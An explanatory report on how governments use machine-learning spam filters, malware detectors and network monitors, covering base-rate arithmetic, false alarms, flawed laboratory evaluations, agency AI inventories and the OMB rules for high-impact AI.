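# AI spam filters, malware detectors and network monitors in government: misclassification, evasion and assessment

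## What do these tools do, and where do governments use them?

Email filters, malware detectors and network monitors are programs that examine messages, files and network traffic and pick out whatever looks harmful. Malware is software that damages a computer, steals data from it or gives an outsider control of it. Government agencies depend on these tools because they exchange mail with the public, hold personal and secret records, and are targets for criminals and foreign intelligence services. The oldest tools look for fixed patterns that analysts have written down. Many current ones use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from many examples. Machine learning has been used in malware detection and traffic analysis for decades, according to the *Issue Brief* on cyber defence from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers.

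All of these tools make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate item that the tool flags or blocks, such as a citizen's email that lands in the junk folder. A false negative is a malicious item that the tool lets through.

### One email, five checks

Suppose a federal agency's accounts office receives a message that appears to come from a building contractor and asks for payment of an attached, overdue invoice. Agencies arrange their defences differently, but they commonly use five tools that could stop the message.

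The receiving mail server first checks the sender. The owner of an internet domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail, and can add a cryptographic signature to each message. The server checks each message against both. If the message fails, the server usually follows the domain owner's published instruction to deliver, hold or refuse it. No person takes part. A pass proves only that the message came from the domain it names, so mail from a criminal's own domain can also pass.

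The spam filter then examines the message's wording, links and formatting, along with the sender's past behaviour, and gives the message a score. The mail system automatically uses the score to put the message in the inbox, the junk folder or quarantine. The recipient cannot see or use a quarantined message until someone releases it.

An attachment scanner compares the attached document with a list of known malware and checks it for suspicious parts, such as a small program embedded in a text document. It may also open the file in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of an ordinary computer, and record what happens. The scanner returns a verdict, and the mail system then removes the attachment, holds the whole message or delivers it.

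If the accounts clerk receives the document and opens it, software on the clerk's own computer monitors which programs start, which files they change and which addresses they contact. An invoice would not normally launch a second program and begin to download files, so this behavior is suspicious. The software may alert security staff, or immediately stop the program or cut the computer off from the network. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small federal agency that decides disputes over workplace safety citations, names two products of this kind, CrowdStrike Falcon and Microsoft Defender, in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025).

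The network monitor is the last tool that can catch the attack. It works from records of which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed. It sometimes also inspects the contents of the traffic, but it may never process the email itself. If the attacker is already inside and the clerk's computer starts sending files to an unfamiliar address at night, the monitor can alert an analyst, and some products break the connection themselves.

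### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

The five checks use three ways of telling harmless from harmful. The simplest is a fixed rule or signature. A signature identifies a known threat by a set pattern, such as a file's fingerprint, which is a short number computed from all of the file's contents. Two different files almost never share a fingerprint, so a match is close to proof. But changing a single character of the file also changes its fingerprint, and a threat that nobody has catalogued yet has no signature to match.

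A classifier sorts new items by comparing them with old ones. Developers collect examples, label each one harmless or malicious, and use software to find which features separate the two classes. A feature is a measurable property of an item, such as a word in an email or a function that a program imports.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Take a training set of 1,000 malicious and 1,000 legitimate messages. The phrase "overdue invoice" occurs in 200 of the malicious messages and 20 of the legitimate ones, so it is ten times as common among the malicious. A link to a week-old web address occurs in 300 malicious messages and 10 legitimate ones, a ratio of 30. One of the plainest classifiers, naive Bayes, multiplies such ratios as though the features were independent of one another. Counting only the features present, a message with both gets odds of 10 × 30, or 300 to 1, that it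 is malicious. As a probability that is 300/301, about 0.997, and this number is the message's score. (The sum starts from even odds because half the training messages are malicious. Real inboxes have a different mix, so the score is not the true chance that a flagged message is harmful.)

The threshold is the score above which the tool treats an item as malicious. If the agency sets it at 0.95, the contractor's message goes into quarantine. Other features can lower the score. Suppose the recipient has written to the sender before, which is true of 10 of the malicious cases and 400 of the legitimate ones. That ratio of 1/40 reduces the odds from 300 to 7.5 and the score to 0.88, so the message reaches the inbox.

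The same calculation produces both kinds of error. An email from a genuine contractor who has just launched a new website, has never dealt with this clerk and is chasing a late payment scores 0.997, so the filter holds a real bill. A fraudulent bill sent from a familiar contractor's hijacked mailbox scores 0.88 and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 would stop the fraudulent bill, but it would also hold every honest message with the same three features.

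Three further problems have names that recur throughout the subject:

- Evasion means changing a malicious item so that a trained classifier judges it harmless. If the thief chose the familiar mailbox in order to bring the score down, the false negative above was a case of evasion.
- Poisoning means corrupting the data from which the classifier learns. Many filters learn from users' reports of what is junk and what is not. If an attacker got 180 extra messages containing "overdue invoice" into the legitimate half of the training set, the phrase would occur in 200 of 1,180 legitimate messages, and its ratio would sink from 10 to about 1.2.
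- Drift is the loss of accuracy as ordinary and malicious items change, and it needs no attacker. Say the agency's contractors all move to a billing service that creates a fresh web address for each customer, and week-old links now occur in 150 of every 1,000 legitimate messages. The true ratio for that feature is now 2. The filter goes on multiplying by 30 until someone retrains it.

Commercial classifiers use far more than three features, and many use neural networks, which build their own features from raw data. They still compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold.

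Anomaly detection, the third approach, does not need labeled examples. The program learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. If a payroll computer sends about 50 megabytes a day to the same dozen addresses and one night sends four gigabytes to an address that no machine in the agency has ever contacted, the detector raises an alert, even if nobody has seen that attack before. It would raise the same alert for a clerk moving old records to a new storage supplier, because it measures only whether activity is unusual, not whether it is malicious. It can also miss an intruder who was already active while the program was learning, because it learned the intruder's activity as normal.

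An agency can use several of these approaches at once. The Government Publishing Office (GPO), which produces and distributes official federal documents, had two machine-learning tools in production by February 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* (2024). One detects malware through static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The other uses anomaly detection to flag any device that operates outside its "known good" baseline. GPO says the malware tool is meant to improve detection and reduce false positives, but the inventory includes no error rate for either tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPO achieved that aim.

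### What governments have disclosed

The fullest public descriptions of such tools in the United States come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend civilian federal networks. In December 2024 CISA listed seven active uses of AI. Two were for office work (a chatbot and a tool that drafted summaries), and a third flagged personal information in threat reports so that analysts could remove it. The other four looked for threats or helped people understand them.

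The largest of these tools analyses traffic data from Einstein, a programme that has monitored the boundary between federal civilian networks and the internet for about two decades. According to Federal News Network (2023), Einstein logs incoming and outgoing traffic, alerts agencies to malicious traffic and blocks some of it. Its sensors produce terabytes of log data a day, more than any team could read. CISA uses unsupervised machine learning, which learns from unlabelled data, to find trends and anomalies in the logs. The tool also links records that analysts would otherwise have to match by hand. Analysts see its output alongside the results of fixed rules, query the data further and decide which alerts to investigate.

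CISA described a similar technique for CyberSentry, a programme that monitors the networks of critical infrastructure operators who have opted in. A third tool uses deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, to help analysts work out what a captured piece of malware does. Analysts otherwise take the code apart by hand (reverse engineering). The CyberSentry and deep learning tools were still at the "initiation" stage in December 2024, while the Einstein tool was in operation, so a tool's listing in an inventory does not prove that it was in use at the time.

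The fourth tool attaches a confidence score to threat indicators, the technical details of an attack (such as a hostile web address) that companies and agencies share through CISA. The score depends on factors such as whether CISA's analysts have seen or verified the details before, and it helps them choose what to review first. Government officials have disagreed about whether the tool is AI. In July 2023, CISA staff told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had not built it as AI. GAO's *Fully Implementing Key Practices Could Help DHS Ensure Responsible Use for Cybersecurity* (2024) reports that DHS kept the tool on the list anyway, saying that it met the broad definition in a 2020 executive order. By December 2024, CISA was describing an "AI-driven decision tree". A decision tree is a chain of questions that leads to an answer,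 and either a person or a learning program can write the questions. Only a tree written by a learning program has training data that an attacker could poison.

CISA also runs Malware Next-Gen, a service that automatically analyses suspicious files and web addresses. SecurityWeek's *CISA Releases Malware Next-Gen Analysis System for Public Use* reported that CISA had opened the service to submissions from any organisation.

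DHS has since published a newer inventory, and most of the changes are in other parts of the department. The version of 28 January 2026 listed 238 uses, 134 of them in the border and immigration agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that active uses had grown by nearly 37% since July 2025, driven partly by Immigration and Customs Enforcement. DHS revised the list again in July 2026, filling in most of the missing information on risk management, reclassifying several tools and retiring four, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The revisions FedScoop described concern immigration, border control, airport security and the Coast Guard, so they don't show whether CyberSentry's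 anomaly detection or the malware tool has moved beyond its first stage.

Two CISA officials have described the agency's direction on AI without giving measurements. CDO Magazine's *CISA to Broaden AI Deployment for Faster Cyber Defense* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the plans of Bob Costello, the agency's chief information officer, included piloting automatic software updates on low-risk systems. In May 2026 Tammy Barbour, CISA's acting chief of application management, said security operations had by far the biggest gains from AI automation, because analysts can sort alerts quickly and concentrate on "what matters versus the noise". She added that "we're still kind of in our infancy", according to CyberScoop's *CISA boasts AI automation improvements to threat analysis, mission support* (2026).

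Government AI inventories omit many everyday tools. US agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, according to FedScoop's account of the consolidated list, but that total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Ordinary commercial filters can also be missing, because *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies report AI for security controls collectively instead of listing each product. CISA's 2024 list left out a commercial cloud security product that uses machine learning to apply rules against data leaks.

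Military networks are larger still. *Disciplined analysis drives comprehensive cyber defense* (Gunn, 2025) describes how analysts at the US Defense Information Systems Agency add their own detection programs to those of commercial suppliers. The analysts draw on network traffic, computer logs and intelligence to protect more than 2.4 million users. Canada's national signals intelligence and cyber security agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), operates sensors that detect and block malicious activity on government systems. By March 2026 it had extended them to all three territories and several provinces, according to its *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). Its malware analysis system, Assemblyline, processed record volumes that year. CSE credits AI in general terms with strengthening cyber defence, but does not give enough detail to show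 how much the sensors' blocking depends on learned models and how much on signatures.

### Advice to an analyst, or action without one

All four of CISA's threat tools from 2024 advise people. When the Einstein anomaly detector flags harmless traffic, an analyst loses a few minutes and the traffic continues. When a tool blocks automatically, the same mistake harms someone else, such as a contractor who goes unpaid or an official whose computer is cut off from the network. That person may not know that a filter was involved. Automatic action is faster, which matters because malware can do its damage in the time it takes an analyst to open an alert. Agencies also don't have the staff to approve each incoming email.

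A tool can act automatically without machine learning. For years a part of Einstein known as Einstein 3A, or E3A, worked from lists. It stopped emails that matched known threat indicators before they were delivered, and it redirected attempts to reach known hostile web addresses to a safe machine. Federal News Network's *The VCR, the iPod and now E3A* reported that CISA had told agencies by email that it would switch both services off on 22 December 2023. CISA judged that the commercial email filters agencies had bought were as good or better, and that the classified indicators in the government's own filter had brought no appreciable benefit over them. Einstein's traffic records and its signature-based intrusion alerts stayed in service. Commercial suppliers thus gained more control over which messages to civilian agencies are blocked, through products that agencies may report collectively.

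The Department of Veterans Affairs has disclosed a tool that uses AI to detect unusual behavior on its network and acts on it automatically. GovExec (2026) found "Forescout: AI Behavioral Anomaly Detection w/ Automated Enforcement" among the department's 215 high-impact uses of AI, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Forescout sells systems that control which devices may use a network. The department runs hospitals, where a device that behaves oddly may be an infected computer or medical equipment on an unusual schedule, and disconnecting the wrong one could interrupt care. CISA identified no use that affected rights or safety in its 2024 list, under the rules of that time. That was a reasonable reading, because analysts reviewed the output of each threat tool before it could have any consequence.

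Tools that an inventory lists as advisory can in practice decide what gets blocked or ignored. CISA's analysts use its confidence scores as advice, but CISA also shares the scores and the indicators with outside partners, who can feed them into their own systems. If a partner blocks every address above a certain score, CISA's advice becomes an automatic decision, and CISA's analysts will not see the result. Ranking has a similar effect inside the agency. If analysts have time to review only the top hundred alerts each day, the program has in practice dismissed the rest.

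The Frontier Model Forum recommends some means of human oversight even where a defence is fully automatic. For email, this can mean little more than having someone check the quarantine afterwards and release messages that were wrongly held. Many products offer a compromise with two thresholds. The tool blocks anything that scores above the higher threshold, where it is seldom wrong. For scores between the two, it only raises an alert and a person decides.

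## How is accuracy measured, and when are most alarms false?

An agency that sets one threshold for blocking and a lower one for alerts needs to know how often the tool makes each kind of error at each threshold. Testers measure this by running the tool on items they already know to be malicious or legitimate. They count how many malicious items the tool flags and how many it misses, and how many legitimate items it flags and how many it passes.

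### Three rates and a curve

The detection rate is the share of malicious items that the tool flags. If a scanner flags 99 of 100 malicious files, its detection rate is 99%. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the tool flags. If the scanner also flags 10 of 10,000 legitimate files, its false positive rate is 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. Of the 109 files the scanner flags, 99 are malicious, so its precision is about 91%.

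Researchers often call the detection rate "recall" and combine it with precision into a single number, the F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when both precision and the detection rate are high.

As the invoice example showed, lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Testers plot the two rates against each other, with one point per threshold, to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from a threshold so high that the tool flags nothing and both rates are zero to one so low that it flags everything and both are 100%. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal between these ends, and a useful tool's curve bows well above it. Changing the threshold only moves the tool along its curve. To raise the curve, developers need better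 features, better training data or a better model.

Precision does not appear on the curve, because it also depends on how many of the items are malicious in the first place.

### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. Out of *N* items, *bN* are malicious, and the tool flags *d* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are legitimate, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, *N* cancels:

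precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the chance that an attack sets off an alarm into the chance that an alarm comes from an attack. The theorem is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged item is malicious equal *b*/(1 − *b*), the odds before the tool examined it, multiplied by *d*/*f*. The ratio *d*/*f* describes the tool, and *b*/(1 − *b*) describes the place where the agency installs it.

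The invoice email scored 0.997 because the calculation started from even odds that a message is malicious, and the email's features multiplied those odds by 300. If one in 1,000 of the agency's real messages is malicious, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same features raise them to 300 to 999, a probability of about 23%.

The two examples below use the same tool, which has a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The first is a network with 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. The second is a mail system that handles a million messages, 40% of them spam. Spam counts as the malicious class here.

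| Per day | Network | Mail system |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items flagged | 99 | 396,000 |
| Malicious items missed | 1 | 4,000 |
| Legitimate items flagged | about 10,000 | 600 |
| Precision | 1% | 99.85% |
| F1 score | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy (share of all items classed correctly) | 99.9% | 99.5% |

On the network, 100 of every 101 alarms are false. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take about 1,680 hours of work, or 210 people on eight-hour shifts. In the mail system, the filter is almost always right when it blocks a message, but it still blocks 600 legitimate messages a day. These errors barely reduce precision because the filter also correctly blocks 396,000 spam messages. The false positive rate shows how likely a legitimate message is to be blocked, regardless of the volume of spam.

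Neither problem is visible in the accuracy figures, and the network tool even has the higher accuracy. A program that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate on that network and catch nothing. In the mail system, a filter that let through only 600 spam messages but blocked 4,000 legitimate ones would have the same accuracy as the filter in the table.

ROC curves can mislead in the same way. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using an artificial data set with one malicious item to every hundred legitimate ones. The ROC curve looked excellent, but a plot of precision against detection rate for the same scores showed that precision was too low for many security uses. For a rare threat, the useful part of an ROC curve is the far left edge, where the false positive rate is close to zero. If a higher threshold cut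 the network tool's false positive rate to 0.001% and its detection rate to 70%, the tool would raise 70 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, a precision of 41%, but would miss 30 attacks instead of one.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to systems that watch computers and networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by how good the test is while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer, who also had other duties. The site's computers produced a million log records a day. It had two intrusions a day, and each left traces in ten records, so the base rate was 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

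At that base rate, even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At the same false positive rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would still have a precision of 58%. If the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision would be 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such a system far more than missed attacks do. Many test results published at the time fell short of the requirement, and several detectors had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The best signature-based system in a trial for the US military came close, though on simulated traffic.

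Axelsson acknowledged two weaknesses in the argument. He had to assume the base rate, since hardly anyone published counts of attempted intrusions. The claim that people stop believing a system when half its alarms are false came from research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had tested it with security staff.

The false positive rate also depends on the unit counted. Axelsson grouped ten log records into one "event", so 100 false alarms a day was 1 in 1,000 events. Counted per record, the rate would be 1 in 10,000, but the officer would still get 100 false alarms a day. A supplier's false positive rate therefore means little unless the supplier also states what it counted. The number of false alarms per day on a network of known size is harder to make look good.

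### What analysts actually receive

Large organisations send alarms to a security operations centre, a team that reviews them and responds to attacks. The most detailed public count is in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It covers 115.6 million network alerts, recorded between April 2018 and July 2022, from the team that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, and compares them with the team's own forensic reports on successful attacks.

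The network monitor produced about 135,000 alerts a day in the first part of the period and 25,000 a day in the second, after the centre had begun to block some sources automatically. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which left almost 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each if all nine worked every day.

For the 14.4 million alerts of the second part, Yang and colleagues worked out the causes with the help of two of the centre's analysts:

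- Successful attacks accounted for 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000. Three attacks produced all of them, and a single break-in to a database server produced 1,101.
- Failed attempts by real attackers, mostly scans for open doors, made up at least 27%.
- Benign triggers made up at least 49%. These are alerts that match their rule correctly but have an acceptable explanation. Some 2.7 million came from outside firms that the centre itself had engaged to test its defences, and 2.6 million from logging failures.
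- The remaining 24% had no cause that the researchers could establish.

Whether an alert is a false positive depends on what counts as malicious. On these figures, the monitor's precision was below 0.01% if only successful attacks count, but at least 27% if failed attempts count too. A supplier could honestly report either number for the same product. The definition also affects training, because a classifier that learns from alerts labelled "malicious" will learn to flag thousands of scans that nobody needs to see if those labels include failed attempts.

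Despite the high volume of alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years set off no relevant alert, and the centre heard of them from users or other sources. Most of the four involved stolen or misused accounts, where the intruder looked like an ordinary user logging in. Yang and colleagues caution that they studied one centre, on an unusually open research network, and had no alerts from software on individual computers. The alerts also came from rules that people had written, not from machine learning, though a classifier in the monitor's place would face the same base rate.

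*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports a survey of 20 people who worked in security operations centres, followed by a qualitative study with 21. Participants said that false positives were common and needed manual checks, but attributed most of them to benign triggers. The study recorded perceptions, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate.

Some of this load is avoidable. *Ruling the Unruly (2025)* found that detection rules took up significantly more of analysts' time if they did not limit repeated alerts, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones. Rules that matched broad characteristics to catch more variants also took up significantly more time, which is the same trade-off as in setting a threshold. One centre that applied the better designs reduced its workload without losing coverage.

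Combining signals can improve precision much more. If the network tool in the table had to raise two independent alarms before anyone looked, the odds of an attack would be multiplied by 990 twice. The tool would then produce 98 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 91%. In practice, alarms are seldom independent, because the same odd but harmless behaviour tends to set off several at once. Even so, Roelofs and colleagues (2024) report that at a company with more than 50,000 employees, a model that combined the outputs of existing tools identified all 592 attacks with only two false positives. Such a model starts from alerts, among which attacks are much less rare than among raw events. Because it works only from alerts, it cannot find an attack that set off none, like the four in Illinois.

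### Why laboratory scores run high

The rates in these calculations have to come from tests, and research tests tend to make detectors look more accurate than they are. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes in the use of machine learning and found at least three in every paper. Most of the evidence on how much such mistakes matter concerns Android apps, because researchers have large collections of both harmful and harmless apps with recorded dates.

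Laboratory tests usually split the samples at random into a training set and a test set. The classifier then trains on some malware that appeared after the malware it is tested on, and is often closely related to it, which no agency can do in practice. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Drebin, a well-known classifier that reads an app's permissions and code without running it, scored an F1 of 0.85 with random splits, but 0.47 when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following four years. For a neural network using the same features, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

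Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. Every training sample must predate every test sample. The malicious and legitimate samples in each test period must both date from that period, or the classifier may merely learn to tell old apps from new ones. And the share of malware in the test must match the real-world share, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They also proposed a measure of drift called Area Under Time. The tester computes the F1 score (or another rate) separately for each of *N* months, averages each pair of neighbouring months, and averages the results:

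AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] × Σ (*P*ₖ + *P*ₖ₊₁)/2, for *k* from 1 to *N* − 1

Here *P*ₖ is the score in month *k*, and a classifier that made no errors would score 1. Drebin, trained once and never retrained, scored 0.72 in its first year of testing, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the next two. The neural network did slightly better in the second year but was no longer ahead by the third.

A classifier of this type can recognise only a list of features that its developers fix during training. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 85% of the distinct features in the test period of a newer Android collection did not occur in the training year. Drift can be slower elsewhere. In *AsmRAG* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, the F1 score of EMBER, an established feature-based model, fell from 0.948 on samples from mid-2023 to 0.905 on samples from the second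 half of 2024.

Many researchers test tools on equal numbers of malicious and legitimate items. This raises the measured precision, because a test with fewer legitimate items produces fewer false positives. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six Android malware detectors. The detectors' F1 scores fell by 19.7% on average when the test set changed from an even split to nine legitimate apps for each malicious one. Even then, 10% of the apps were malware, a far higher base rate than the 1 in 100,000 in the network example.

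Researchers commonly label malware using VirusTotal, a service that shows how many antivirus products flag a file. They might, for example, count a file as malware if at least four products flag it and discard files that only one to three flag. In AndroZoo, the largest Android collection, this rule discards over 56% of the files that any product flags, according to *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2026). The discarded files are the doubtful ones, which a filter in real use would still have to judge. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt one data set with a threshold of two products instead of 15, a leading classifier's Area Under Time, a measure of performance over time, fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

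If near-identical copies of an app are in both the training set and the test set, a classifier can score well by memorising them. Tegegn and Rubin tested six detectors on apps from 13 years, removing the copies and keeping the samples in time order. On apps from Google's store, the detectors' F1 scores ranged from 65% to 93.5%, depending on the years, while papers in the field typically report about 95%. The researchers also built a deliberately naive classifier that used only each app's package name, the identifier its developer gives it. It did about as well as the six detectors, and sometimes better, which shows that good scores can come from patterns unrelated to harmful behaviour.

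Chow and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the malicious apps came from one group of app stores and the legitimate apps from another. One classifier, Drebin, scored 0.90 on a test set built the same way. It scored 0.08 when they swapped the origins in the test set, because it had learned to recognise the store.

Test scores can still be unreliable when the three *TESSERACT* conditions are met. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on two respected data sets that met the conditions and covered the same years, and all five scored higher on one set than on the other. This was partly due to chance in the choice of dates. On one of the sets, Drebin scored 0.63 when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, but 0.80 when both years were moved forward by one. Chow and colleagues recommend repeating the test over successive periods and reporting the average and the spread. They also built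 a new data set, covering 2021 to 2023, to avoid the known faults, and the best of the five detectors averaged 0.46 on it. Of 42 data sets from the literature, 40 broke three or more of their recommendations.

These low scores come from research classifiers that nobody retrained. Commercial products receive frequent updates and use other evidence, such as a sender's reputation, so an agency should not expect its scanner's score to halve in two years. It should not expect the 95% reported in published papers either. The figure that applies to an agency is one measured on its own recent traffic, in time order and with the natural proportions of malicious and harmless items.

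### Letting costs set the threshold

An agency with trustworthy rates must still choose a point on the curve, and that choice depends on the loss each error causes. Let *F* be the loss from flagging a legitimate item, *M* the loss from missing a malicious one, and *p* the probability that a given item is malicious. Flagging the item has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*F* and passing it has an expected loss of *pM*, so flagging is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

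If an agency judges that losing a citizen's message is 50 times as bad as delivering one piece of spam, its filter should block a message only when the probability that it is spam exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. If checking an alert costs $10 of an analyst's time and an intrusion would cost $100,000, the alert is worth checking when the chance that it is real exceeds about 1 in 10,000. An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is well worth reading, since $10 of work averts an expected loss of $1,000. A monitor can therefore be useful even when most of its alarms are false. The first limit is the supply of analysts or, if Axelsson was right about human operators, their willingness to take the next alarm seriously.

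The formula requires a true probability rather than a raw score. The invoice email's score meets the 98% threshold, but its true probability is 23%.

The measured errors show how the best setting depends on how serious a miss is compared with a false positive. Kan and colleagues trained Drebin with different shares of malware in the training data and counted its mistakes over four years of later apps. Changing the share shifts the balance between the two errors much as changing a threshold does. The last three columns total the errors, counting each false positive as 1 and giving a miss a different weight in each column.

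| Malware in training data | False positives | Misses | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 | 18,253 | 80,801 | 315,356 |
| 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | **16,452** | 69,456 | 268,221 |
| 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 | 22,462 | **64,098** | 220,233 |
| 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 54,769 | 78,281 | **166,451** |

The best version depends on how much worse an agency considers a miss than a false positive. The version trained on 55% malware had the best F1 score over the four years. But if an agency counted each miss as 20 false positives, that version's weighted error total would be a third higher than that of the version trained on 95% malware. A supplier that tunes a product for the best F1 score has in effect decided for its customers how to weigh misses against false positives.

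An agency can delay its response to an alarm rather than act at once or do nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the system pointless, and proposes rules for how long to wait.

Waiting also gives an attack time to continue. In the database break-in at the Illinois centre, the intruder got in at 03:42, and the first alert came two minutes later, when the compromised server began to scan other machines. An analyst cut the server off at 07:11. By then it had made more than a thousand attempts to log in to computers outside the centre.

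## How do governments assess these tools?

An agency can set a threshold by weighing the consequences of each kind of error only if someone has measured the tool's errors on the agency's own traffic. In the United States, two sets of rules could lead a civilian agency to have those errors measured. The AI rules cover how a tool's output affects people, and the information security rules cover whether the agency has protected its systems. The White House budget office (OMB) sets the AI rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum keeps the two processes separate, so an official who accepts the risk of an AI tool has not also given it security approval. Neither set of rules requires an agency to publish a false positive rate or a detection rate.

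### When a security tool counts as high-impact

M-25-21 covers AI that agencies build, buy or use, except in national security systems, which have their own policies. Its definition of AI excludes programs that follow only human-written rules, so a list of malware signatures falls outside it. OMB allows no exemption based on the type of model or the number of parameters, so even a model as simple as the three-feature invoice filter would count as AI.

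Most of the obligations apply only to high-impact AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
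- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

Security tools could meet several of these conditions. A monitor that disconnects a hospital device can affect a patient's health, and a filter that holds a claimant's email can delay a service. Each agency judges for itself whether the effect is significant.

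The words "principal basis" matter more. When a filter blocks a message automatically, its score is the whole basis for the action. When a tool advises an analyst, the agency can argue that the analyst's judgement is the basis. OMB says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but it accepts that AI can contribute to an important decision without being a principal basis for it. An agency could therefore treat a program that ranks alerts as low-impact, even if its analysts never reach the lowest-ranked alerts.

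OMB also lists 15 purposes for which it presumes that AI is high-impact. None mentions email filters or malware detectors by name, but one is the "blocking, removal, hiding, or limitation of the reach of protected speech". This phrase describes the moderation of public posts more naturally than ordinary mail filtering, and no agency is known to have applied it to the latter. Read literally, though, it could cover any government spam filter, because a citizen's email criticising a policy is protected speech, and a filter that quarantines it hides it from the official it was meant for.

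An agency can decide that a use on the list is not high-impact, but an official must give the chief AI officer the reasons in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies made this decision for 110 uses in the 2025 inventories, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventories, found that many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said it would be much easier to determine whether the AI was part of the decision at all. Under Friedler's test, a program that ranks alerts would clearly count as high-impact wherever the alerts concern something important.

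### What high-impact status requires

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put seven minimum practices in place for each high-impact use. For a network monitor that disconnects suspicious devices, they would work roughly as follows:

- *Testing before deployment.* The agency tests the monitor against the results it expects in real use. If the supplier will not reveal the code or training data, the agency must test from outside. It can feed the tool examples and observe the output, or send the supplier test data and receive the results. The second method leaves the supplier in charge of the test.
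- *An impact assessment.* The agency records the tool's purpose, benefits, costs, data and likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
- *Monitoring.* The agency looks for unforeseen effects and for changes in the tool, its surroundings or its data, which includes drift.
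- *Training.* The staff who operate the monitor learn how to interpret its output and act on it.
- *Human oversight.* Where practicable, the tool has a fail-safe that limits serious harm. OMB accepts that a safety mechanism may have to act before a person can approve it, provided that the agency settles who is accountable.
- *Review and appeal.* People affected by a decision can get a timely human review "when appropriate". This would be hard to provide for email, because the sender of a quarantined message may not know that anyone held it.
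- *Feedback.* Staff and, where appropriate, the public can comment on the tool.

An agency that carried out the first and third practices on its own traffic, in time order and with the natural mix of items, would have the figures it needs to set a threshold. OMB does not prescribe that method or any particular measure of error. It encourages agencies, "where practicable", to test all the AI they buy, high-impact or not, in real-world conditions and to make sure that suppliers have not trained the product on the test data.

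OMB lists evasion as a source of risk, describing it as someone "purposefully inducing AI to misclassify an input". None of the seven practices requires agencies to test for it. An agency that tests its monitor only on ordinary traffic and recorded attacks could still comply.

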